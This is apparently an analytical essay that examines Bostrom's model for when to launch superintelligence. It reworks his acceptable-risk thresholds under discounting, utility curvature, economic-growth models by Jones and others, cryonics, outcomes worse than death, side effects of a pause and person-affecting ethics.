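with κ set to 0.004. He chose that value so that both functions show the same aversion to proportional gambles at about 65 discounted QALYs, the value of a successful launch when life afterwards is twice as good. The next table adds the refinements one at a time. The waits are Bostrom's, and the thresholds follow from his formulas.

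| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Best wait for a 50% risk at 10% progress |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting | 44% | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| The same, with power utility | 61% | 8.4 years |
| The same, with exponential utility | 69% | 7.4 years |

With power utility, 3% discounting and no improvement in quality, the threshold is 35%. In the timing model with doubled quality, moderate risk aversion lowers the risk at launch from 24.7% to 20.6%, so Bostrom is right that it does not overturn his timing results. But his claim that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting holds only if life afterwards is better as well as longer, or if people hardly discount the future at all.

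The power function is also infinitely steep at zero, so the first moments of life before a gamble are worth a great deal. As a result, immediate launch is never exactly optimal if there is any risk. For a 20% risk and progress of 0.1% a year, Bostrom's table gives a wait of 3.1 days. For a 5% risk, the formula gives about eleven minutes, which the table lists as an immediate launch. These waits are artifacts of the function and have nothing to do with safety research.

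Bostrom's model may also count impatience twice, once in ρ and once in γ, because the surveys may not have separated it from risk aversion. Someone who discounts at 3% a year and has no other aversion to risk would value 20 certain years at 1.74 times 10 certain years. Raising the number of years to the power of 0.8 gives the same ratio, and 0.8 is well inside the range that the surveys report. Removing the impatience from either ρ or γ would move the launch date, in a direction that depends on the quality of life afterwards.

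### Can surveys about ordinary lives say anything about 1,400 years?

People answering these surveys think about years or decades. Many different curves fit their answers about equally well over that range and then diverge. Suppose one researcher fits a power function with γ = 0.26, so that 40 years are worth 1.67 times as much as 20. Another fits an exponential function to the same ratio, which requires κ to be about 0.02. Between 10 and 40 years, the two curves never differ by more than about 8%. Extended to 1,400 years without discounting, they give

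- Power function: 1,400 years are worth 13.9 times as much as 40, and the highest acceptable risk is 93%.
- Exponential function: 1,400 years are worth 1.8 times as much as 40, and the highest acceptable risk is 45%.

Survey answers about ordinary lifespans cannot settle which function is right. Bostrom reports that power functions usually fit these answers better, but a better fit over a few decades of life is weak evidence about the following thirteen centuries.

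Bostrom's own results look less sensitive than this because he applies both functions to discounted totals. Discounting at 3% has already reduced the 1,400 years to 33, or 65 if quality doubles, so both functions cover only a small range of values. The discount rate therefore accounts for most of the effect that appears to come from the surveys. He acknowledges that the exponential function can imply much more caution when the discount rate is low and the gain in quality is large.

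The exponential function differs from the power function in having a ceiling. With κ at 0.02, no life can be worth more than 50 times the value of a first year, however long it lasts. Any ceiling on the value of life-years also limits the acceptable risk, which cannot exceed

1 − (value of 40 more years)/(highest possible value)

The limit on acceptable risk is 80% if the best possible future is worth five times as much as 40 more years, but 9% if it is worth only a tenth more. The view that about seventy years make a full life puts an extreme ceiling on the value of extra years. But such a ceiling need not apply to the quality of those years, so someone who accepts it could still take a large risk for a much better life.

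A related problem concerns the condition that people would give up the same fraction of a long life as of a short one to be healthy. The power function satisfies this condition. If an illness takes away a fifth of the value of any period of life, the power function implies that 10 years of illness are as good as 7.4 healthy years, and 1,400 years of illness as good as 1,036. Under the exponential function with κ at 0.02, 10 years of illness are as good as 7.8 healthy years and 40 are as good as 29, so the fraction changes little within an ordinary lifetime. But 1,400 years of illness are as good as only 80 healthy years, so someone with this attitude to risk would give up more than 1,300 years to be well.

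The better fit of power functions is indirect evidence that the rate stays roughly constant over ordinary lifespans. For people with little time left, Bostrom cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and patients who were still alive a year later would give up even less. This could mean that people value time more as they have less of it, or that they get used to poor health. The study also found that people who make decisions for such patients underestimated the patients' reluctance to give up time. If people can misjudge the wishes of a patient they know, their guesses about how they would value their own ninth century of life deserve little confidence.

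QALYs can still describe such lives if someone supplies the missing values, but those values would be assumptions about how much a very long life is worth. Thresholds of 93% and 45% would both be compatible with the surveys.

### When the prize is wealth

*The A.I. Dilemma*, which came out before Bostrom's paper, found a much stronger effect of curvature in a model where the benefit of AI is economic growth. In the first of the paper's two models, Jones supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year for as long as it runs, that each year of running it carries a 1% chance of extinction, and that society chooses when to switch it off. Running it for another year is worthwhile if 10% more consumption outweighs a 1% chance of extinction, which it does as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption.

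In the United States, a year of life is worth roughly $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption of about $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because more consumption does less for them while they have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on γ, which here measures the curvature of utility from consumption. It is not comparable with Bostrom's 0.26, which applies to life-years. (In his power function, a γ of 1 or more would make immediate death infinitely bad, so no risk would be acceptable.)

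If γ is 1, the ratio reaches ten only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is up by 57% and the cumulative risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is already too high at the start, and society should never switch the AI on. Jones made up both yearly risks for illustration.

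His other model has a single risk of extinction at the start, like the risk at launch in Bostrom's model, and allows for AI to extend life. The next table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction. "Unlimited consumption" means a singularity in which AI makes people infinitely rich at once. In the columns with longer lives, yearly mortality falls from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

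| Curvature of utility from consumption | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The figure for infinite wealth is only 7.1% because the utility of a year of life has an upper bound. When γ is 2, that utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so a year is worth 6 now and can never be worth more than 7. Someone who already has six-sevenths of the best possible life should accept at most a one-in-seven chance, or 14.3%, of losing it to get the rest. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver part of the improvement anyway, which halves the figure to 7.1%.

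Longer lives avoid this ceiling because they add years instead of improving the ones people already have. Ignoring growth, the threshold in Jones's model is one minus the ratio of mortality plus discounting after AI to mortality plus discounting before it. With a discount rate of 1%, that is

1 − (0.5% + 1%)/(1% + 1%) = 25%

which accounts for most of the 26.5% to 30.4% in the bottom two rows. It is also the formula behind Bostrom's 44%. With Bostrom's mortality figures and a 1% discount rate, it gives 69%. On this point the two authors don't disagree about method. Jones considers a doubling of life expectancy and Bostrom a 35-fold increase.

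Curvature matters a great deal if the only gain is wealth, and economists disagree about its value. Jones prefers 2 or more, partly because a value of 1 or less implies that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, challenges this in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, his slides on a later paper by Jones. He starts from studies of what people pay to reduce their risk of death, in which a 1% rise in income goes with a rise of about 0.5% to 1% in the value of a life. Subtracting one-sixth, the inverse of the ratio of six above, gives a curvature of roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

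If Lashkari's range is right for all levels of wealth, Jones's case for caution about gambling for growth disappears. But the studies compare people at incomes that exist today, while the model covers consumption that is 55 times higher or infinite. As with the 1,400 years, this means extrapolating far beyond the evidence. Jones's argument from the implausible result does address consumption at those levels, but it relies on an intuition that a defender of lower curvature may not share.

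### Pausing before growth

Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting for safer AI. Houlden's 2024 summary of Jones's paper for non-economists adds this option, along with ordinary growth of 2% a year when AI is off. Ordinary growth weakens the case for taking the risk, because people become richer without AI. In one setting, it shortens the best period for running AI from 37 years to 15, and in another it means AI isn't worth running.

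Houlden then considered a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth at 30%. The pause raised welfare only when curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. The largest gain was about 3% of the discounted value of the future, and typical losses were around 0.4%. When society could choose the length of the pause, and each year of it cut the risk by about 10%, the best length was five years in one case and 13 in another. The 13-year pause lowered the yearly risk from 1% to 0.27%.

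Low curvature favours a pause in Houlden's model, whereas more risk-averse people wait longer in Bostrom's. The results differ because a launch in Bostrom's model is all or nothing, so a cautious person can reduce the danger only by waiting. In Houlden's model, society can also run the AI for a shorter time. People with high curvature choose a shorter run, which leaves so little total risk that a pause would reduce it only slightly. Houlden later found an error in the code for choosing the length of the pause, which had settled on local optima instead of searching for the best one overall. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in more settings, so the rule that high curvature leaves no reason to pause is less certain than it first appeared.

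### Where the models part

Binder's model from 2021 leaves out wealth, quality of life and individual lifespans, and asks only how humanity can maximise its chance of surviving. Waiting exposes humanity to a background risk of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, and launching brings a one-off transition risk. Superintelligence is assumed to end the background risk if the launch succeeds. If that risk is δ a year, the best moment to launch is when

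P = δ/(δ + r)

This is Bostrom's bound for an infinite prize, with the risk of extinction in place of individual mortality and discounting. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, safety improves by 10% a year and a launch today has a 20% chance of catastrophe, the stopping level is 0.9% and humanity should wait 29 years. With the same starting risk and rate of safety progress, but using the 2.5% yearly risk that an individual dies and no discounting, the same formula gives a stopping level of 19% and a wait of five months.

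Binder concluded from this that publishing a new safety technique could increase the danger. A government might face a 1% yearly risk of destruction in a nuclear war, and would then launch AI once the chance of it causing a catastrophe fell to 8.7%. If the technique lowered that chance from 12% to 6%, the government would have reason to launch at once, although humanity as a whole should wait until the chance is below 1%.

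The most important assumption is what people would escape by launching superintelligence. If it is only the small yearly chance that humanity dies out, the acceptable risk is around 1%. If it is poverty, or merely not being richer, the acceptable risk depends on the curvature of utility from consumption and can be anywhere from 2% to over 90%. If it is their own deaths, that curvature hardly matters, and the acceptable risk depends on how much longer they would live and how much they discount the extra years. In Jones's model, when γ is 3, halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 1.9% to 26.5%.

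The effect of discounting also reverses in Jones's model, depending on whether people live longer. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, Jones lowers the discount rate, net of the birth rate, from 1% to −0.45%. This reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives do not get longer, because the future that society could lose counts for more, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they do. In these models, caring more about the future can therefore justify taking more risk if lives become much longer.

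### Paying for safety

All the timing models take the rate of safety progress as given, but societies can spend money to raise it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming and asks what share of national income would be worth spending to make it safer.

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones also points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

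His model starts with a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best policy is still to spend 8.3% of GDP a year.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from a range of 0% to 2% and varying how much of it spending can remove, how effective the spending is, the value of life and the time available. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. These figures exclude any value placed on future generations. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present population raises the average to 18.4%.

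Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the baseline, the removable risk threatens lives worth about 60% of a year's GDP, and the first dollar spent over the decade returns about three dollars. It would return 30 cents if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or 60 cents if the risk stayed at 1% but spending were one-fifth as effective. The case for spending therefore depends on how effective it is, which Jones had to assume. Spending nothing is best in a third of his simulations because he allowed for the possibility that the risk is very small or very hard to reduce.

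If money can speed up safety work, it may do more than waiting. In Bostrom's basic model, doubling the rate of progress from 10% to 20% a year lowers the stopping level from 18.6% to 9.8%. Launch would then be safer, and for a 50% risk today it would also come sooner, after 7.3 years instead of 9.4. Lashkari questions whether safety spending can be separated so neatly from the pace of development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. A licensing rule or a mandatory test, for example, could improve safety partly by causing delay, and the deaths that Bostrom counts would then have to be weighed along with the money spent.

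## Which outcomes does the calculation leave out or weigh wrongly?

In every model so far, people face an ordinary life if nobody launches, a much longer and perhaps better one if a launch succeeds, or death if it fails. Critics say the long life is assumed to be so valuable that nothing else can compete with it. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom agrees that a superintelligence that worked as intended could probably extend life radically, but he doubts that people want this as much as the calculation implies. He expects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

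That is a guess, and people might also refuse because they don't believe in the prize. But we can use the model to work out what follows if he is right. Suppose extra years count for nothing, so that life expectancy stays at 40 and a successful launch only makes life twice as good. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to 50%. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, people should launch when it reaches 9.6% instead of 18.6%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait grows from eight months to seven years.

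### Long life without superintelligence

DaystarEld, a commenter on the online version of the paper, objected that medicine might defeat ageing without superintelligence and that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is. Another reader answered that Bostrom does model lower death rates. DaystarEld replied that Bostrom works out what would follow from a medical breakthrough but not the chance of one, so in his main tables he in effect treats that chance as zero.

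A small extension of the basic model shows how much this matters. Let b be the yearly chance that medicine brings everyone's death rate down to 0.07% without superintelligence. If nobody ever launches, a person can then expect to live

(1 + b/m1)/(m0 + b) years

If b is 1% (about a one-in-three chance over 40 years), life expectancy without a launch is 429 years instead of 40. The highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching then falls from 97% to 69%. If b is 2%, it falls to 54%. The drop is large because a person now has a fair chance of living to see the breakthrough (29% if b is 1%), and an immediate launch would risk losing that chance too.

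The launch date moves much less. If people can wait as long as they like once the breakthrough arrives, the stopping level becomes

P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r + b)

so the chance of a breakthrough has the same effect on the stopping level as faster safety progress. With b at 1% and safety progress at 10% a year, the level falls from 18.6% to 17.3%, and the best wait for a 20% risk grows from eight months to about 16. DaystarEld's objection therefore does most damage to the claim that launching at a very high risk beats never launching.

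The historical trend gives little support for the figure of 1% a year. Bostrom (2005) reported in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension* that life expectancy in the best-performing country had risen by about three months a year for 150 years. Forty more years at that pace would add ten years, which lowers the 97.1% threshold only to 96.4%. Curing diseases one at a time would not be enough either. Bostrom quotes a 2002 statement by Olshansky and two colleagues that slowing ageing would do far more for health and length of life than eliminating heart disease, cancer and stroke.

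Some forecasts of medical progress are much faster. According to Haggstrom, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, hopes AI will compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. In August 2026 Amodei wrote that most human disease could be cured in about five to ten years. But the AI he has in mind may itself be close to superintelligence, so his forecast is little evidence of what medicine could do without superintelligence. Bostrom, replying to readers in 2026, judged that technical progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far.

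He also expects clinical trials and worldwide distribution to delay new treatments. The same obstacles could slow treatments invented by a superintelligence, but in his basic model everyone receives them at once. This inconsistency hardly affects the launch date. If the treatments arrived ten years after a successful launch, success would be worth about a fifth less, but the stopping level would fall only from 18.6% to 18.5%. This is because launching now and launching later would lose value in the same proportion.

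One reader called the choice between superintelligence and no progress a false dichotomy, since narrower AI could bring large benefits without the autonomy that makes superintelligence dangerous. Bostrom accepts that specialised systems might speed up longevity research. He takes this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible, when those systems would be most capable.

### What if death rates change before the launch?

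Bostrom examines a breakthrough in a model where safety progress varies over time. Once a system is ready to launch, its risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. The table gives the best waits for a system that is ready today, assuming that life after a launch is twice as good as life before it and that people are moderately averse to risk.

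| Death rate while waiting | Discount rate | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, 2.5% a year | 3% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Falls to 0.07% a year | 3% | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years |
| Falls to 0.07% a year | 1.5% | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |
| Doubles to 5% a year | 3% | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

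Waits of 1.3 and 6.3 years recur because safety progress slows abruptly at those points, which makes them natural places to stop.

Bostrom says that, at a 3% discount rate, the breakthrough lengthens the pause, "but not dramatically so". That is fair for low risks, but an 80% risk calls for a wait of 18 years with the breakthrough, compared with six without it. The remaining reason to hurry is almost entirely impatience for a better life. Without discounting or any improvement in quality of life, people who already had the long life would have no reason to risk it.

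The prospect of a breakthrough against aging could delay the best launch date even before the breakthrough arrives. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. The first five years would carry the ordinary risk of death and the other 45 a tenth of it, so the whole wait would be about as deadly as 9.5 years are today (5 + 0.1 × 45).

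Bostrom thinks a sudden change for the worse is more likely. AI systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make biological weapons, guide swarms of armed drones or raise the stakes between rival states until they go to war. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would be a disaster for people alive today even if humanity later recovered. These dangers favour an earlier launch, as the last row of the table shows. But Bostrom gives no estimate of how likely they are, so DaystarEld's complaint also applies to this argument for launching earlier.

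### Cryonics

Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. One reader noticed that Bostrom's case for a desperate gamble applies at least as well to cryonics. A dying person has little to lose by trying it, and a failed attempt doesn't kill anyone else.

Suppose that everyone who dies before the launch is preserved, that revival requires a successful launch, and that revival then works one time in four. Someone who dies before the launch then loses, on average, only three-quarters of the long life she might have had. With safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait for a 20% risk grows from eight months to just over three years.

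Another reader thought it absurd to launch immediately at a 50% risk, with safety progress of 1% a year, if a superintelligence could probably recover people from preserved brains. Launching now gives everyone a 50% chance of a long life. If humanity waits until a launch is almost safe, nearly everyone alive today will die first, and their chance of a long life will be roughly the chance that preservation works. Cryonics would therefore need close to even odds of success to justify so long a wait.

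Bostrom agrees that better cryonics would be a good way to lengthen the best delay. He sees a decent chance that existing methods have been adequate for decades, yet almost nobody uses them, partly because preservation would cut people off from the society they know. While so few people use cryonics, it gives its customers a reason to prefer a later launch but hardly changes the best date for everyone else. He thinks people would accept longevity medicine more readily, though expensive treatments might not reach enough of the world to matter. If people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, he would expect the person-affecting view to favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

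### Outcomes worse than death

Health surveys allow negative weights, such as the one for the worst state in the new British set. To measure such a state, interviewers commonly describe ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state, and ask how many healthy years alone would be just as good. Someone who answers four would give up six healthy years to avoid ten bad ones, so the weight is −0.6. An answer of zero gives −1, the lowest weight this method can record.

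Bostrom's formula uses only positive weights and counts a failed launch as death, which scores zero. One reader objected that a failure could be much worse than that if it left large numbers of people in servitude that they could never escape. Suppose a fraction f of failures gives everyone 1,400 years at a weight of −w. Launching now is then better than never launching if the risk of failure is below

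(1 − m1/m0)/(1 + f × w)

If a tenth of failures end this way at a weight of −1, the threshold falls from 97% to 88%. At a weight of −10, it falls to 49%. With 3% discounting, the threshold starts at 44% and falls to 40% and 22% respectively. Only the product of the share f and the weight w matters, so one failure in a hundred at −10 has the same effect as one in ten at −1.

Counting these outcomes also delays the launch, because it divides the stopping level in the basic timing model by the same 1 + f × w. If safety progress is 10% a year, putting a tenth of failures at −1 adds 11 months to any wait that was already worthwhile, and putting them at −10 adds 6.6 years.

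The reader's main fear was that powerful people would align an AI to themselves and use it to rule everyone else forever. The AI would be doing what its owners wanted, so this outcome would count as a success in a model where extinction is the only failure. If a tenth of the outcomes counted as successes meant 1,400 years at a quality of −1 for everyone else, the threshold would still be 96%. At −10, no launch would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were zero. Waiting would help only if people used the time to settle who controls the AI, since research that makes it more obedient would not restrain its owners.

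Another reader doubted that servitude would last once machines could do every job better than people. Owners who were merely selfish might support everyone else if it cost them almost nothing. The critic answered that powerful people also enjoy dominating others, and a third reader added that some would be sadists nobody could restrain. Such machines would remove the most common motive for forced labour. But people whose work is worthless also can't bargain by withholding it, so their treatment would depend on the goodwill of whoever was in charge.

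One reader took Bostrom to have excluded fates worse than death as "arcane", although his list of arcane topics doesn't mention them. Another replied that they are "hardly arcane", because they happen every day, and that medicine capable of curing all disease could also be used to inflict far worse fates. That is a good answer to anyone who calls 1,400 years of health mundane but 1,400 years of misery outlandish, because both need the same technology.

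The cures and centuries of misery aren't equally likely, because developers are trying to produce the cures, whereas the misery would require an AI or its owners to keep people alive against their interests. The figure of one failure in ten is only an illustration. Even a weight of −1, the worst that the interviews can record, lowers the threshold by only nine points. Such fates would halve the threshold only if they were much more common than one failure in ten or much worse than anything health surveys measure.

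### Failures that people survive

Bostrom allows that the tolerable chance of losing control could be above 97%, because some people might survive. How much higher it could be depends on how the survivors live. If half of humanity survived a failed launch and lived out an ordinary 40 years, the threshold would rise only to 98.6%. If that half lived 1,400 healthy years instead, no chance of failure would be too high.

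Dividing the earlier threshold and stopping level each by 1 − v accounts for both these cases and the fates worse than death, where v is the average value of a failed launch as a fraction of the value of a successful one. v is zero if everyone dies, positive if enough people live well afterwards, and negative if misery outweighs any good that remains. The table assumes safety progress of 10% a year and no discounting.

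| Average result of a failure | v | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Stop waiting when risk is | Wait for a 20% risk | Wait for a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of humanity lives 1,400 healthy years | 0.5 | any | 37.3% | none | 2.8 years |
| Everyone dies | 0 | 97.1% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| One failure in ten means 1,400 years at −1 | −0.1 | 88.3% | 16.9% | 1.6 years | 10.3 years |
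| One failure in ten means 1,400 years at −10 | −1 | 48.6% | 9.3% | 7.3 years | 15.9 years |

"Risk" here means the chance of any failure, so the threshold is higher in the first row partly because each failure kills fewer people. The two adjustments can cancel each other out. If half of humanity lived well after a failed launch but one person in twenty faced 1,400 years at −10, v would be zero and the original results would return. Anyone who raises the threshold because people might survive a failure should therefore also consider the survivors' quality of life.

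### Side effects of trying to pause

A temporary pause might become permanent, and of the harmful side effects Bostrom lists, this would change the calculation most. If the chance of a pause becoming permanent is 1% a year and a permanent ban would leave people with their ordinary 40 years, then at 10% safety progress the stopping level rises from 18.6% to 24.2%. The best wait for a 50% risk falls from 9.4 years to 6.9, and a 20% risk no longer justifies waiting.

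Bostrom describes how superintelligence could be postponed repeatedly even if everyone's preferences were consistent. The people in charge may always be neither very old nor very ill, so they have good personal reasons to wait a few decades. By then, a new group has replaced them and has the same reasons. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

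Several of his other points also favour a shorter pause or none, though for different reasons:

| Possible side effect | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|
| Work continues in secret or in less cooperative countries | The actual launch may come no later, and may be less safe, so a pause is worth less |
| Poor regulation creates paperwork without reducing the danger | The launch comes later but no safer, which favours going sooner |
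| People remain exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could reduce | The death rate while waiting is higher, so the best date is earlier |
| Chips and algorithms improve during the pause | Risk may jump when the pause ends, which favours a shorter pause or steady development |
| Warnings go unheeded and no disaster follows | Later warnings carry less weight, so the actual launch may come too early |
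| Campaigning draws attention to AI's strategic value | Governments may race harder, bringing the actual launch forward |

One reader called most of the list straw men. The reader argued that many of the items describe a failed pause, which need not be worse than deliberately going faster. In the reader's view, a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and would end only when there was broad agreement to end it. The reader added that controls on nuclear material and chemical weapons have not produced a totalitarian world, and that AI companies were already playing down the risks without a pause.

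These objections apply mostly to bad pauses, but they still matter because someone deciding whether to support a pause has to consider the one that governments are likely to adopt, and nobody can guarantee that it will cover everything and end at the right time. Bostrom calls the ways a pause could backfire "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities, so the length of his list doesn't show how serious the risks are overall.

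He suggests that a campaign for a pause, besides attracting money for safety research, could lead the world to prepare more seriously even if no pause followed. Both benefits would speed up safety progress, which can make the best launch date earlier or later. Doubling the rate of progress from 10% to 20% a year brings the best date forward if the risk today is 50%. If the risk today is 20%, it lengthens the best wait from eight months to 3.2 years, because each year of waiting reduces the risk by more.

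Bostrom notes that other policies could slow AI too, including export controls on chips, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers. Any delay they cause counts in their favour if AI would otherwise arrive before the best date, and against them if it would otherwise arrive later.

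## What changes if future generations count?

The calculations about length of life have so far counted only people alive today. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom concluded that if possible future people count equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. In his 2026 model, the same reduction is worth a delay of about six months.

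### The argument of 2003

The argument has four premises:

1. With advanced technology, humanity could spread beyond Earth and support an enormous number of people.
2. Their lives would be worth living, and a good life counts equally whenever it takes place.
3. This future could last billions of years, whereas anything we do now will bring it forward or hold it back by decades at most.
4. Our actions can change the chance that humanity survives to have such a future.

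For the first premise, Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about ten trillion stars. If each star supported ten billion people, 10^23 people could live at once, and every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

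These numbers look like an argument for haste. But arriving early adds only a little to a very long future, while extinction removes all of it. Suppose the future would last a billion years. One more percentage point of extinction risk costs 1% of it on average, which is as bad as arriving late by

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years

Bostrom therefore advises utilitarians to "Minimize existential risk!" He adds that people who value art, character or relationships should mostly agree, as long as they think value adds up across people and counts the same whenever it occurs.

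The number of people doesn't affect this comparison, because a year lost to delay contains as many lives as a year lost to extinction. The result depends on how long the future lasts, so the argument also assumes that humanity will be almost entirely safe once it has spread out. If a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction remained forever, humanity could expect to last only another 1,000 years, and reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth roughly ten years of delay. Discounting future welfare at 0.1% a year has the same effect. Bostrom thinks his conclusion holds with some discounting, but even this rate is too high for the figure of ten million years.

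The argument doesn't require waiting ten million years for superintelligence, because safety work would remove nearly all the risk long before then. If the risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, a billion-year future with no other dangers would justify waiting about 160 years, until the risk was around one in 100 million. Other dangers shorten the wait. In Binder's model, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, it was only 29 years.

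### Why the two results are so far apart

In the 2026 model, each living person has 1,120 expected life-years if the launch happens at a 20% risk and 1,134 if it happens at 19%, a gain of 14 for one percentage point. Waiting a year without any safety progress lowers the expected total by about 27, because 2.5% of people die before the launch. A one-point reduction in risk is therefore worth about half a year of delay. The table shows how much delay a one-point reduction is worth at other starting risks, followed by two versions of the 2003 argument.

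| Who counts | Longest delay worth accepting for one percentage point less risk |
|---|---|
| People alive today, 5% risk | 5 months |
| People alive today, 20% risk | 6 months |
| People alive today, 50% risk | 10 months |
| People alive today, 95% risk | 15 years |
| Everyone who might live, with a lasting 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | about 10 years |
| Everyone who might live, in a secure future of a billion years | over 10 million years |

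In the 2026 model, raising today's risk from 5% to 50% doubles the acceptable delay, while counting everyone who might live in a secure future multiplies it by about 20 million. People who agree on every probability in the model can therefore still disagree widely about how long to wait.

Bostrom had described both positions in 2003. He wrote that if no living person could expect to enjoy the distant future, someone who counts only the living should regard extinction as a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. But he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of a life-extension breakthrough within our lifetimes below about 1%. Even a small chance of such an enormous benefit gives the living a reason to hurry.

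### The case for counting only the living

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. People who die in a catastrophe lose something, but people who are never conceived cannot, because they never exist. In the philosopher Jan Narveson's version, we should make existing people happy but are neutral about creating more happy people. Ordinary morality about parenthood is similar, in that couples may have no children but have strong duties to any they do have.

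Giving possible people equal weight also has consequences that many find hard to accept. If 10^23 people could live at once for a billion years, cutting existential risk by one part in a billion billion would be worth more than the remaining lives of everyone alive today. A tiny and unverifiable gain in safety could then justify almost any sacrifice of living people. A person-affecting view avoids this conclusion because it leaves possible people out of the calculation.

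### Two objections to person-affecting views

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the first objection famous as the non-identity problem. Suppose a woman will have a child with a serious illness if she conceives now, and a healthy child if she waits three months. Most people think she should wait. But the healthy child would be a different person, so having the sick child harms nobody, as long as that child's life is worth living.

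The same problem arises for superintelligence. Two ways of launching it could be equally good for everyone now alive, while one leaves later generations with barely tolerable lives under a permanent dictatorship and the other leaves them free and prosperous. The two futures would contain different people, so the dictatorship would make nobody in the later generations worse off. Anyone who counts only people now alive has to be indifferent between the two launches.

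Some defenders respond by adding a minimum standard. They still put existing people first, but rule out creating a miserable person when they could easily have created a happy one instead. They argue that possible people who didn't know which of them would exist could never agree to that choice. This standard deals with the dictatorship problem, but it gives no reason to have any future generations at all, since people who never exist have not been treated badly.

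The second objection is that person-affecting views are indifferent to extinction. If everyone became infertile tomorrow but lived happily to old age, the only loss on these views would be any harm that childlessness did to the living. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a historical version of this objection in the comments on Bostrom's paper there. He argued that, by the same analysis, earlier generations should have staked everything on very small chances of immortality.

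The formula for launching now or never counts only people who are already alive. Suppose people in the year 1300, with 30 years left to live, had a potion that would either kill all of humanity or let everyone then alive live for 1,400 years. Under the formula, they should drink it if the chance of success is above 30/1,400, or about 2.1%. At odds close to that, the potion would probably have killed everyone, and nobody born since 1300 would have existed. Anyone who is glad that people in 1300 had no such potion, or thinks it would have been wrong to drink it, gives at least some weight to people who did not yet exist.

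Another reader objected that the formula treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people. If future generations count even slightly, the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have descendants. Most people would already be appalled by the second, a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, even if a lottery chose the survivors. The argument makes very high thresholds much harder to defend to anyone with mixed views, though it doesn't refute the formula.

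### The dispute over Bostrom's premise

Kulveit's complaint that QALYs miss some preferences is partly about future generations. He wrote that existing people want happy children, a world they can understand and "the world not to end". A view that counts only living people can still respect that last wish, so Kulveit was objecting to the combination of counting only the living and counting only the length and quality of their lives.

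Bostrom said that AI could make the world easier to understand, and that most people already rely on devices and institutions they don't understand. He expects concern for ageing parents, which favours an earlier launch, to roughly cancel out concern for children, which favours a later one. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he had postponed.

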